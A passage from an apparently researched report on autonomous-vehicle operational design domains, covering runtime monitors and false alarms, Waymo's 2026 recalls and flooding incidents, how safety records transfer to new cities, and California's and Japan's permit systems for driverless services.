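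Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine measures of this kind in a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain conditions by their probabilities. Suppose that at night a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in dry weather and 95% in rain, and the rain sensor indicates a 70% chance of rain. The estimated detection rate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 99% = 96.2%, and the car can respond when the rate falls below a set minimum. This makes better use of an uncertain sensor reading than a yes-or-no rule. But the result depends on the model's probabilities, which experts supply at first. The software is a proof of concept.

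### Inputs unlike the training data

A network may also fail because a scene is unlike those in its training data. Dario and colleagues distinguish such failures from leaving the domain and from errors on familiar scenes. The table applies their distinction to a car whose domain excludes snow.

| Problem | Example | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the domain | It starts to snow | Sensor readings against the stated limits |
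| Unfamiliar input inside the domain | A carnival float on a sunny street | The image against the training data |
| Error on familiar input | The car misses an ordinary pedestrian | The network's internal signals and output |

The distinction affects who is at fault. A car that stops for snow is keeping to its stated limits, whereas one that stops for the carnival float has failed at something its manufacturer designed it to do, even if stopping was safe. Manufacturers also can't assume that the training data match the domain. In Dario and colleagues' test case, only 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside the domain they had defined.

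That test case was an aircraft system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Without monitoring, it made an error on 20% of 2,212 test images. The researchers added three monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and angle with the limits of a normal approach. Another compared the image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges with those of the training images. The third checked for unusual values inside the network. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

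| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Domain limits | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal signals | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught almost as many errors as the total they caught separately. But the first two did little better than a monitor that rejected images at random, which would reject equal shares of wrong and correct results. Only the monitor of internal signals clearly picked out errors. The researchers say that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

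They also tested the last two monitors on artificially degraded images. With moderate blur, the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected every image, including the 58% that the network had handled correctly. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, it caught 16% of the errors. The monitor of internal signals performed worst when the network made the most errors. Under the heaviest noise, the network made errors on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught 6% of those errors.

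Christensen and colleagues excluded monitors that are themselves neural networks from their method for computing a domain from recordings, because each monitor would need its own training, safety argument and operational design domain.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a car spends 0.1% of its driving minutes outside its domain. Its monitor detects 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, the car is outside its domain for 100, of which the monitor detects 95. It also raises 999 false alarms in the remaining 99,900 minutes, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

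Adding a second monitor can make this better or worse, depending on how the car combines the two monitors' outputs. The table assumes two equally good monitors whose mistakes are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Minutes outside the domain caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Either of two monitors | Nearly 100 | 1,988 | 5% |
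| Both monitors together | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Dario and colleagues rejected a result if any monitor flagged it, so each extra monitor caught more errors but also rejected more good results. Rejecting a result only when both monitors flag it works much better here, though misses rise from 5 to 10. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a dirty lens can mislead two monitors at once.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the weather. In a storm that puts the car outside its domain 20% of the time, 96% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A car should therefore respond to weaker signs that it is leaving its domain when the forecast is bad.

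With one monitor, there are about 10.5 false alarms for every real one. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a missed exit from the domain does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a needless stop. A flood easily meets that test, but rain slightly above the limit probably does not, so each condition needs its own threshold.

Ünal and colleagues warn that an unnecessary fallback, such as a needless stop, is also a hazard in dense traffic. Fortune reported that during the San Francisco power cut, other drivers had to swerve around Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions.

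### Slowing down instead of stopping

A car that may be leaving its domain can restrict what it does instead of stopping, for example by driving more slowly, not overtaking or avoiding motorways. These restrictions are less disruptive than a stop, so the car can apply them on weaker evidence.

A car can make up for a shorter detection range by slowing down. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 100 m from about 105 km/h. If rain cuts the distance at which it detects obstacles to 30 m, it can still stop in time from 54 km/h. If the domain sets a lower speed limit for rain, slowing to that limit also keeps the car within its domain.

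Waymo used both kinds of restriction in 2026, after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. It first limited freeway driving while it worked on the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the later remedy, which makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ways to help.

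Slowing down helps when the car might otherwise see an obstacle too late to avoid it, but it helps much less when the car should not be on that stretch of road at all.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. It "was pulled into an active waterway", Waymo said in a statement quoted in Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Another Waymo car in the city had been caught in high water about two weeks earlier.

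The car's sensing worked, but its response was wrong. According to the recall report, on faster roads the software might slow down but not stop for a lane it had identified as possibly impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. The report describes this as a change to the system's approved "scope of operation". The road may therefore have been inside the domain as Waymo had previously defined it, in which case even a perfect check against the stated limits would not have stopped the car.

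The new limits did not prevent another incident on 20 May, when more than two inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that one of its cars had to be recovered and that the flooding held up "a handful" of others. According to The Next Web, the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory. Waymo said that these alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring, but it did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to flooding with another cause, such as a burst water main. Weather forecasts don't cover that case, so the car itself has to recognise the water and stop.

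An Atlanta passenger said her taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. If she is right, the car also needed to monitor conditions during the fallback, because the stopping place it selected was worse than the road.

Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in six American cities after the May storms. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that cars that could not get through flooded streets also caused the traffic jams in San Francisco on 18 November. If those cars stopped short of the water, the monitoring had improved since April and the remaining problem was where they stopped, but if they drove in and stalled, the April fault or a similar one remained.

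### What would show that a monitor works

A test of the monitor has to include enough real exits. If the monitor catches about 60 exits in a row, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. The exits must be separate events, because 60 minutes of one storm are closer to one observation than to 60. If each exit lasts ten minutes and the car is outside its domain 0.1% of the time, collecting 60 exits takes about 10,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars could do that in a day, but it would need far longer to collect 60 floods. Closed-track tests with water of known depth could supply some of the rarer cases.

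Alarm records alone cannot show when the car left its domain without raising an alarm, so somebody has to establish independently when it was outside. Reviewing recordings at random is slow, since 10,000 random minutes would include only about ten outside the domain. It would be more efficient to review the minutes when a nearby weather station, or another car on the same street, reported bad conditions. A smaller random sample would help find the exits that those sources also missed.

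The test also has to cover the car's response, because the San Antonio car would have passed a test of whether it detected the water. For each exit from the domain, an operator should record when the car detected the change, what it did next and where it ended up. The operator should also report needless stops for the same period, because otherwise a company could improve its detection rate just by making its cars stop more often.

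Remedies need the same evidence. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026 with improved handling of construction zones. In November, after California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred it from the state's freeways, it issued another recall because its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Before letting the cars back on freeways, a regulator could ask Waymo to rerun the new software on recordings of every earlier closure its cars had entered, and then to drive past several hundred new closures with a safety driver on board. The recordings would show whether the known failures were fixed, and the new closures would show whether the software could handle layouts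 its engineers had not seen.

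## Carrying safety evidence to new cities and conditions

A company that widens its domain has a safety record from the places where it already drives but little or none from the new ones. Waymo's published safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, all in five urban areas. How well that record predicts safety in a sixth area depends on how that area differs from the first five.

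### What each kind of widening reopens

A safety argument connects a developer's claims that a car is safe to the evidence for them. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) divides it into arguments about the product, the development process, compliance with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the reasoning. Developers who enter a new district mainly need to revisit the argument about context, while those who introduce a new vehicle need to revisit the one about the product.

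| Widening | What mostly carries over | What the developer has to show again |
|---|---|---|
| More area in the same city | Vehicle, software, climate, traffic law | Maps, unusual junctions, stopping places, capacity of remote staff |
| Freeways and higher speeds | Vehicle, climate | Detection range, braking, closed lanes, where the car can stop |
| Airports | Low-speed driving | Crowded kerbs, temporary layouts, the airport's own rules |
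| Night | Roads and traffic law | Detection in the dark, tired or drunk road users |
| Rain | Roads and traffic law | Sensor range, grip, flooding |
| Snow | Very little | Grip, hidden lane markings, blocked sensors, narrowed roads |
| A new country | Vehicle, part of the software | Signs, traffic law, local habits, sometimes the side of the road |
| A new vehicle | Maps, knowledge of the city | Sensors, brakes, backup systems, how the software handles the car |

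Freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but a car at 65 mph has about three and a half times the kinetic energy it has at 35 mph. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable on a city street but is much more dangerous on a freeway, so the fallback needs new evidence even if the driving does not. Waymo first offered Bay Area freeway rides on selected trips, then to more riders over time, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

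Moving to a new country changes more driving conditions at once than any other kind of expansion. Waymo sent test vehicles to Tokyo to adapt its technology to local traffic patterns and road features (The Robot Report, 2025).

### Reweighting the old record

The simplest way to carry a record to a new place is to split it by condition and recombine it in the proportions found there:

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

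R is the expected number of incidents per million miles in the new place. Each *p* is the share of driving there that happens in one condition, and each *r* is the cars' past incident rate in that condition. Suppose a fleet has 2 incidents per million miles on dry roads and 6 in rain.

| City | Dry share | Rain share | Calculation | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 | 2.8 |
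| B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 | 4.0 |

City B's rate is 43% higher, although the cars drive no worse in either condition. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the software had gotten worse. Human drivers also crash more in rain, so a fair comparison requires reweighting their record in the same way.

The calculation can't give a single rate when the fleet has no record in one of the conditions. Suppose driving in city C is 70% dry, 20% rainy and 10% snowy, and the fleet has never driven in snow. The expected rate is 2.6 + 0.1*s*, where *s* is the unknown rate in snow. If *s* is the same as the rate in rain, the expected rate is 3.2, but if *s* is 100, it is 12.6. Another 50 million miles in cities A and B would not narrow that range.

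The operator may not need to know *s* precisely. If human drivers in city C have 5 incidents per million miles, the cars match them on average as long as *s* is below 24. About 125,000 miles in snow without an incident would show that *s* is below 24 at 95% confidence. This is a lenient test, because good driving on dry days could make up for bad driving on snowy ones. A stricter regulator would compare the cars with people driving in snow.

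The operator could also exclude snow from the domain. The remaining shares then scale up, and the expected rate is 2.9. But the service loses a tenth of its driving, and the cars have to get off the road before the snow settles.

Reweighting also assumes that "rain" means the same thing in both places. Rain that runs off a street in one city may flood a low crossing in another, like the one a Waymo car encountered in San Antonio. Finer categories help, but they leave fewer miles in each. Three kinds of weather, day and night, and four types of road make 24 combinations. A fleet with 10 million miles would average about 417,000 miles in each. At a rate of 2 incidents per million miles, that is less than one expected incident per combination.

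### What the city records show

The table compares Waymo's own figures for crashes that injured anyone with the results of an independent study of all crashes serious enough to report to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried out the study, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human benchmark | Difference | Teoh and colleagues, all reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
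|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |

The best evidence that safety results carry over to new cities is that Waymo's injury crash rate varies less between cities than the human benchmark does. The human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's highest rate is only about 1.7 times its lowest. In September 2025, Waymo had driven too few miles in Atlanta to compare its cars with human drivers there (Waymo, 2025). A forecast based on the other four areas would have been about six injury crashes in Waymo's first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and the published rate implies seven.

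An earlier version of the table on Waymo's website listed reductions in injury crashes of 71% in Phoenix, 89% in San Francisco, 62% in Los Angeles and 81% in Austin, so the results held as the miles grew. But both versions give running totals that share many of the same miles, so they would hide a recent deterioration.

Austin's crash rate, 3% above the human rate, is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Early results from a new city are often this uncertain, whether they look better or worse than human driving.

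The two sources disagree most about San Francisco, mainly because they chose different human drivers for comparison. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo raises the police figures by about half to allow for unreported injuries. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower.

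Neither comparison covers freeways, and Waymo notes that none of its data include appreciable snow. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies. Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate, for example, whether Tesla's record carries over from one geofence to the next. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. This method covers every company that reports crashes, but it doesn't give crash rates.

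### Local habits, rare events and new software

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still handle a local situation badly. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta kept passing school buses that had their stop arms out while children were getting off. Those two areas have some of Waymo's largest reductions in injury crashes. Illegal passes rarely end in a crash, so they hardly affect the crash rate, but each one puts children at risk.

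Differences in local custom also limit how far safety evidence carries over. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars pull into cycle lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. According to the head of the city's bicycle coalition, the company said customers expect this. A city with stricter enforcement or busier cycle lanes would need different behaviour, and the San Francisco record would not show whether the cars could manage it.

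A safety record also becomes weaker evidence when the software changes, because earlier versions drove those miles. This applies in every city, but a launch often combines a new city with a recent software release, and sometimes with a new vehicle. If crashes then rise, the operator has to work out which change caused the increase.

Defenders of transfer can answer that a company also gathers evidence in each new city. It maps the streets, drives them with specialists on board and can replay recordings in simulation with the new software. These steps should find frequent problems, such as an odd junction on a busy route, but are much less likely to find a flood that comes twice a year.

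### Forecasting a city with no record

Insurers have to set a price before the first car arrives in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 Waymo crashes from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. The model makes forecasts for a new city by giving more weight to data from cities with similar roads, population density and human crash records.

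| City | Most similar existing city | 95% interval, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The upper end of the forecast range for Miami is about 250 times the lower end. The middle estimates, between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, are of little use because the four existing cities had between 2.9 and 10.2. The forecasts seem to leave out the software version behind most of the crashes, which multiplies the crash rate by about six in the model.

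Denver has the narrowest interval because its streets resemble those of Austin and Phoenix. But driving in Denver differs mainly because of snow, and the model includes rain and fog but not snow, so the interval should be much wider.

Jang also left out each city in turn and predicted it from the other three. Assuming that every city had the same rate gave very poor predictions. Allowing the rates to differ worked much better, but adding the measure of similarity gave no detectable improvement with only four cities. In simulations where the measure was correct by design, about twelve cities were needed for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage. Waymo's public service reached 14 cities in 2026, so a real test may soon be possible.

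Better mileage data would help as much as data from more cities. Jang had to estimate each city's miles from its share of Waymo's total up to December 2025, which gave Austin 7.3 million miles for the eleven months. Going by Waymo's later figures, its cars drove about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone. Austin's apparent rate, the highest of the four, is therefore probably about twice the true one. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require mileage by month and location, which would make such estimates unnecessary.

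### Readiness tests before launch

Crash data is only available after a launch, so the decision to launch needs other evidence. Waymo approves each software release against its own guidelines. It also keeps a safety case, a formal explanation with evidence of why the system is safe enough to drive without a person. It later uses crash rates to check both. A release approved one month may be used in a new city the next, so the approval has to cover conditions there as well.

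*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) shows how engineers can reuse an existing safety argument. Its example is the claim that automated lorries driving between depots cause no unreasonable risk when they leave their domain. Engineers keep the general argument, add the lorries' domain as context and supply new evidence for the claims that the domain affects. They then use measurements from the road to tell when the argument needs updating. Doing the same for a new city would identify the claims that depend on the place.

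Independent tests can check a company's own judgment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third-party programme with two tests, one of specific driving skills and one that estimates a crash rate. The researchers tried both on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware.Universe had 6 of the 14 skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

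The tests can clearly identify a system that is far from ready. It is less clear whether they can distinguish a good system from a slightly better one, which is the relevant question for a company with Waymo's record. The tests would be most useful for a new city if the simulated traffic behaved like the traffic there.

### How California approves a wider domain

In California, two agencies must give approval before a company can charge passengers for driverless rides in a new area. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive there. The company states its operational design domain in its application and must amend the application before expanding the area. The DMV approves if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

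The Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service and requires a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach the company during a trip and what happens if someone threatens them. A company that wants to change its operations in a way that materially affects the plan has to submit a new version, and the public has 20 days to respond.

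| Expansion | DMV approval | Filed with the commission | Commission approval | Days from filing | Protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 | 5 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | 0 |
| Sacramento, San Diego, larger Bay Area and Los Angeles areas, and a new vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 | 2 |

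San Mateo County and Los Angeles's transport department were among those that protested the first of these expansions (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). The California Public Utilities Commission (2025) received no protests about San José.

The 2026 request was much larger. Waymo's permit had covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San José and, in the Los Angeles area, mainly the city itself (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The new area takes in 18 counties from Sonoma to San Diego (Electrek, *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties*, 2026). Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) submitted a revised passenger safety plan for the larger area and for the Ojai, a van that joins the company's Jaguars.

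The other limits did not change. Waymo (2026) states that the domain includes all road types and speed limits for both vehicles, on the same terms as in March 2025. Electrek adds that it allows driving in rain, fog and hail, by day or night, but not in widespread snow or ice. The approval therefore changed how often the cars would meet each condition, such as Sacramento's dense winter fog, which the domain already permitted.

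Two bodies objected to Waymo's request, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System feared that stopped cars would block buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco power cut. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that cities should have a say. Its taxi advisory committee raised similar objections and asked the commission to refuse the request. Another 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support, including groups representing blind people and cyclists, and groups opposed to drink-driving.

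The commission's staff rejected both protests as outside the scope of the review, which covered only whether the passenger plan met existing rules. They referred questions about safe driving to the DMV, and questions about local control and competition to a separate rulemaking. The staff did ask Waymo in May for more detail on unaccompanied children and on rider safety during major disruptions. Waymo's reply described its age checks, its incident teams and how it communicates with riders, and nobody protested it.

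The approval added no new conditions, and Waymo could start charging for rides the same day. Waymo itself promised to expand gradually, as quoted in Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). Staff had limited their review, so the commission's proceeding never examined whether the record in San Francisco and Los Angeles was good evidence for San Diego, which was for the DMV to judge.

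Waymo's own steps in San Diego were slower than the legal ones required:

- During 2025 it took cars there on a trial visit and then began training emergency crews, as Waymo's *From the road* (2025) describes.
- In July 2026 it prepared to remove the specialist from the driver's seat, at first carrying only employees (Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced this).
- After the August approval it admitted its first public riders, and on 14 October Waymo opened the service to anyone with the app.
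- At the end of October it extended the area north to La Jolla.

Sacramento was at an earlier stage, and Waymo had been testing there for weeks with technicians in the cars, according to KALW's *Waymo expanding to Sacramento, San Diego* (2026). The Ojai rollout was faster. All riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles could book one of the vans five days after the approval, according to Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026).

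The October additions in California were all inside the area approved in August. Waymo extended its Los Angeles service down the coast to Torrance and its Bay Area service to more places in the south, including Berryessa station (Waymo, 2026). Outside the state, it expanded further south in Nashville and nearly doubled its coverage in the east of Orlando. Each step was a small expansion to roads and weather similar to those already covered, and the existing safety record supports this kind of expansion best.

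### How much evidence a new city needs

Operators could settle much of this question by publishing a forecast before each launch. It would give the expected share of driving in each condition, the crash rate for that condition in existing cities, and the total number of crashes expected. At Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 15 million miles in a new city should produce about ten. If a regulator raised an alarm at 16 or more crashes, it would have about an 84% chance of detecting a true rate double the forecast, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the forecast were right. Atlanta had not reached 15 million miles by June 2026. Minor crashes are about eight times as common, so they could give a similar warning after roughly 2 million miles.

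If the forecasts held in a dozen varied cities, a regulator could reasonably accept shorter supervised trials in places where all the conditions are familiar. If they failed, the pattern of failures would matter more than their number. Forecast errors in the first few hundred thousand miles in each city would suggest that the cars have to learn each place, and the regulator could require a longer trial everywhere. If the errors were confined to one condition, the regulator would need local evidence about that condition only.

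The supervised trials could provide an earlier signal if engineers sorted the specialists' interventions by cause and reported the share whose cause had never been recorded in another city. If that share were near zero in San Diego, and again in Sacramento, it would be good evidence that the existing record covers most of what the system would encounter in Californian cities.

Snow needs a separate test. Waymo now carries the public in Denver and has announced plans for Detroit. If Waymo drives in snow in Denver and reports those miles separately, others could use them to forecast Detroit's winter crash rate and then compare the forecast with the actual rate.

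## Japan's permits for Level 4 driving

In Japan, the authorities set the conditions for each driverless vehicle, and so far they have mostly done so for one short route at a time. The transport ministry must approve the vehicle, and the prefecture's public safety commission, a civilian board that oversees the police, must permit the service. In California, by contrast, Waymo stated its own domain, and two agencies then cleared it to charge for driverless rides across 18 counties.

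### Two approvals

The vehicle approval concerns what the Road Transport Vehicle Act calls an automated operation device. In the English translation by SIP-adus, a government research programme, the device must keep records of its operation and be able to replace everything a driver does in perceiving, predicting, judging and operating the vehicle, "under the conditions specified by the Minister". The minister sets these "operating environment conditions" separately for each device, and they are the legal form of the operational design domain. Under J3016 the domain is whatever the manufacturer designed the system for, but in Japan a public authority has to write it down before the vehicle can run.

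The second approval is a permit for "specified automated operation", which means running a Level 4 vehicle on a public road with nobody in the role of driver. An amendment to the Road Traffic Act, in force since 1 April 2023, created this permit. It does not cover private cars, according to the Jiji Press (時事通信) report *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023).

A Kagoshima prefectural police notice on how to apply the law, *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (鹿児島県警察, 2023), explains the reasons for the second approval. A Level 4 device takes over the driving, but drivers also have duties that no device can perform, such as helping the injured after a crash. Current systems also have difficulty following a police officer's traffic directions or making way for an ambulance. The permit makes a company and its staff responsible for these duties, and the commission checks beforehand how they will carry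 them out.

The law treats a trip as ordinary driving if anyone has the job of operating the controls when traffic requires it, even if that person sits in a distant office and never has to intervene. A company can therefore test Level 4 software with a safety driver and without a Level 4 permit. *自動運転の実現に向けた警察の取組について* (成富, 2025), a set of National Police Agency slides, explains that the test needs no police permission if the car has normal controls and a driver in the seat, and obeys the usual rules.

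| | Vehicle approval | Operating permit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Road Transport Vehicle Act | Road Traffic Act |
| Who decides | Transport minister or a regional transport bureau | Public safety commission of every prefecture on the route |
| Subject | A device and its operating environment conditions | One operator's plan for a route, with days and times |
| First granted | 30 March 2023 | 11 May 2023 |

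### What an application contains

The operator submits a plan, and the Kagoshima police tell their staff to reject vague entries. The notice gives examples of both kinds.

| Entry | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Route | "Between A and B" | A line drawn on a map |
| Times | "Daytime" | Weekdays from 9 am to 5 pm, one round trip an hour |
| Load | "Parcels" | The goods that a mobile shop will carry and sell |
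| Weather | "Not in bad weather" | No rain or fog so heavy that the vehicle cannot detect the traffic around it |

The first three entries are easy to check, but the weather entry is harder because it defines the limit by what the vehicle can detect. An inspector with a rain gauge could not tell whether a trip broke the rule. Under BSI's taxonomy, the entry would give a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and the interval over which to average it.

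The commission then applies five criteria:

1. The vehicle has a Level 4 device, which stops it safely by itself if it develops a fault or its conditions no longer hold.
2. The plan stays within the operating environment conditions.
3. The operator and its staff are likely to carry out their legal duties properly.
4. The service will not seriously obstruct other traffic.
5. The service carries people or goods and benefits local residents.

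The commission must consult the transport minister on the first two criteria and the mayor of every municipality on the route on the fifth. It may also ask the governor, the road authority, academics or residents' associations. A mayor has no veto, but the commission must take any objection into account and normally publishes it. California's reviewers, by contrast, treated local control as outside their scope when they approved Waymo's expansion.

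Under the fourth criterion, a Japanese commission also asks, before a service launches, how long a stopped vehicle would block the road and whether staff could reach it quickly. San Francisco had to deal with this problem after launch. The commission can refuse a service whose vehicles would stop too often or drive very slowly on a busy road.

### The supervisor and the people who attend

Every permitted service has an operation supervisor, either on board or at a control centre with remote monitoring equipment. The equipment must continuously receive sound, the vehicle's position, and clear pictures of the inside of the vehicle and everything around it. The supervisor must be able to talk to people in and near the vehicle. The supervisor must also continuously check that the equipment works and end the operation at once if it does not, but nobody has to watch the pictures all the time.

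This is much stricter than J3016, which does not require a Level 4 vehicle to have any remote link. A network failure in Japan would stop every remotely monitored vehicle in the affected service. That would be a small nuisance with three carts on a quiet path, but with a hundred taxis in Tokyo it would resemble what happened during the San Francisco power cut. A committee member said in May 2026 that operators also find it unclear what counts as constant communication in a tunnel, according to the minutes of a government working group on regulatory reform (規制改革推進会議, *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回）議事録*, 2026).

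When the supervisor works remotely, the operator must also name site staff who can go to a crash. The law sets no time limit for their arrival, but the police check how long they would take to reach any point on the route from their base, and whether the operator has enough people on duty.

### After a crash

After a crash, the supervisor of a remotely monitored service must call the fire service, send site staff to clear anything dangerous from the road, and report the crash to the police. Until the ambulance arrives, there may be no employee at the scene to help the injured, so a commission can require the operator to ask passengers for help.

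The local police chief can then halt the service immediately, for up to 30 days from the day of the crash. The operator gets a hearing within five days of the halt. The halt is meant to keep the vehicles off the road while the commission decides on a longer penalty, which takes time because it must hear the operator first. Under the Kagoshima notice, police should use this power whenever the vehicle's own behaviour seems to have caused the crash. They cannot use it if, for example, another driver ran into the back of a vehicle waiting at a red light.

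The commission can suspend a permit for up to six months, or revoke it, if the operator or its staff broke the law, if the plan no longer meets the five criteria, or if the operator has become disqualified. A crash alone is not a ground for these longer penalties. Revocation bars the company, and anyone who was a director when the grounds for revocation arose, from holding a permit anywhere in Japan for five years. The police advise operators not to restart after any crash until the cause is known and steps have been taken to prevent another, and a commission can make this advice a binding condition.

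Finding the cause of a crash is a weak point. デジタル社会推進会議's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the government's plan for automated transport, still lists a body to investigate automated-vehicle crashes among the things Japan needs to set up soon. It also notes that the reasons for an AI system's decisions are hard to verify afterwards.

### Eiheiji

The first permitted service runs in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture. According to the transport ministry's announcement, *国内初！ 運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について* (国土交通省, 2023), the vehicles are Yamaha electric carts that AIST, a national research institute, converted for automated driving. They follow an electromagnetic wire in the ground for about 2 km at 12 km/h, a trip of about ten minutes. Jiji Press reported that the carts seat seven and run on a path reserved for cyclists and pedestrians, with one person supervising three carts.

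AIST's carts already had a Level 3 approval from March 2021. The ministry published its conditions in 国土交通省's *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可*, and they show what a domain looks like in Japanese law:

- Place: about 2 km of the Eiheiji path, a former railway line, with guide wires and radio tags along the route.
- Weather and light: no rain or snow heavy enough to hide pedestrians, no dense fog, no night driving.
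- Traffic: no emergency vehicle on the path.
- Vehicle: at most 12 km/h, on the wire, with a magnetic signal it can detect.
- Surface: not icy or otherwise unstable.

These limits remove most of what makes driving difficult. A cart that reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², stops within about 4.4 m from 12 km/h, so it needs to detect a person only a few metres ahead. The wire keeps it on course, and the path has no ordinary car traffic to merge with.

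The ministry approved the vehicle on 30 March 2023. Machizukuri ZEN Connect, the local company that runs the service, registered on 2 May to carry paying passengers and received its operating permit on 11 May, as 国土交通省's *国内初！運転者を配置しないレベル４での自動運転移動サービスの開始について* (2023) records. The service started on 21 May, 52 days after the vehicle approval. The approvals came quickly, but the town had been running the carts at Level 3 since 2021, so the authorities already knew the service.

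In December 2022, a participant in an economy ministry working group promoting automated driving said that Eiheiji's very limited domain would not be enough for wider use, according to 経済産業省's *令和４年度自動走行ビジネス検討会 自動運転移動・物流サービス社会実装 WG* (2022).

### Targets and results

In December 2022 the cabinet set a goal of driverless services in about 50 places by around fiscal 2025 and in at least 100 by fiscal 2027, according to a transport ministry official's presentation, *自動運転の実現に向けた取り組みについて* (林, 2023). Japan's fiscal years end in March, so the first deadline has passed.

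| Target | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 50 places by March 2026 | 12 permits ever granted by May 2026, two of them in the same city |
| At least 100 places by March 2028 | 37 local projects received grants in August 2026 to start by then |
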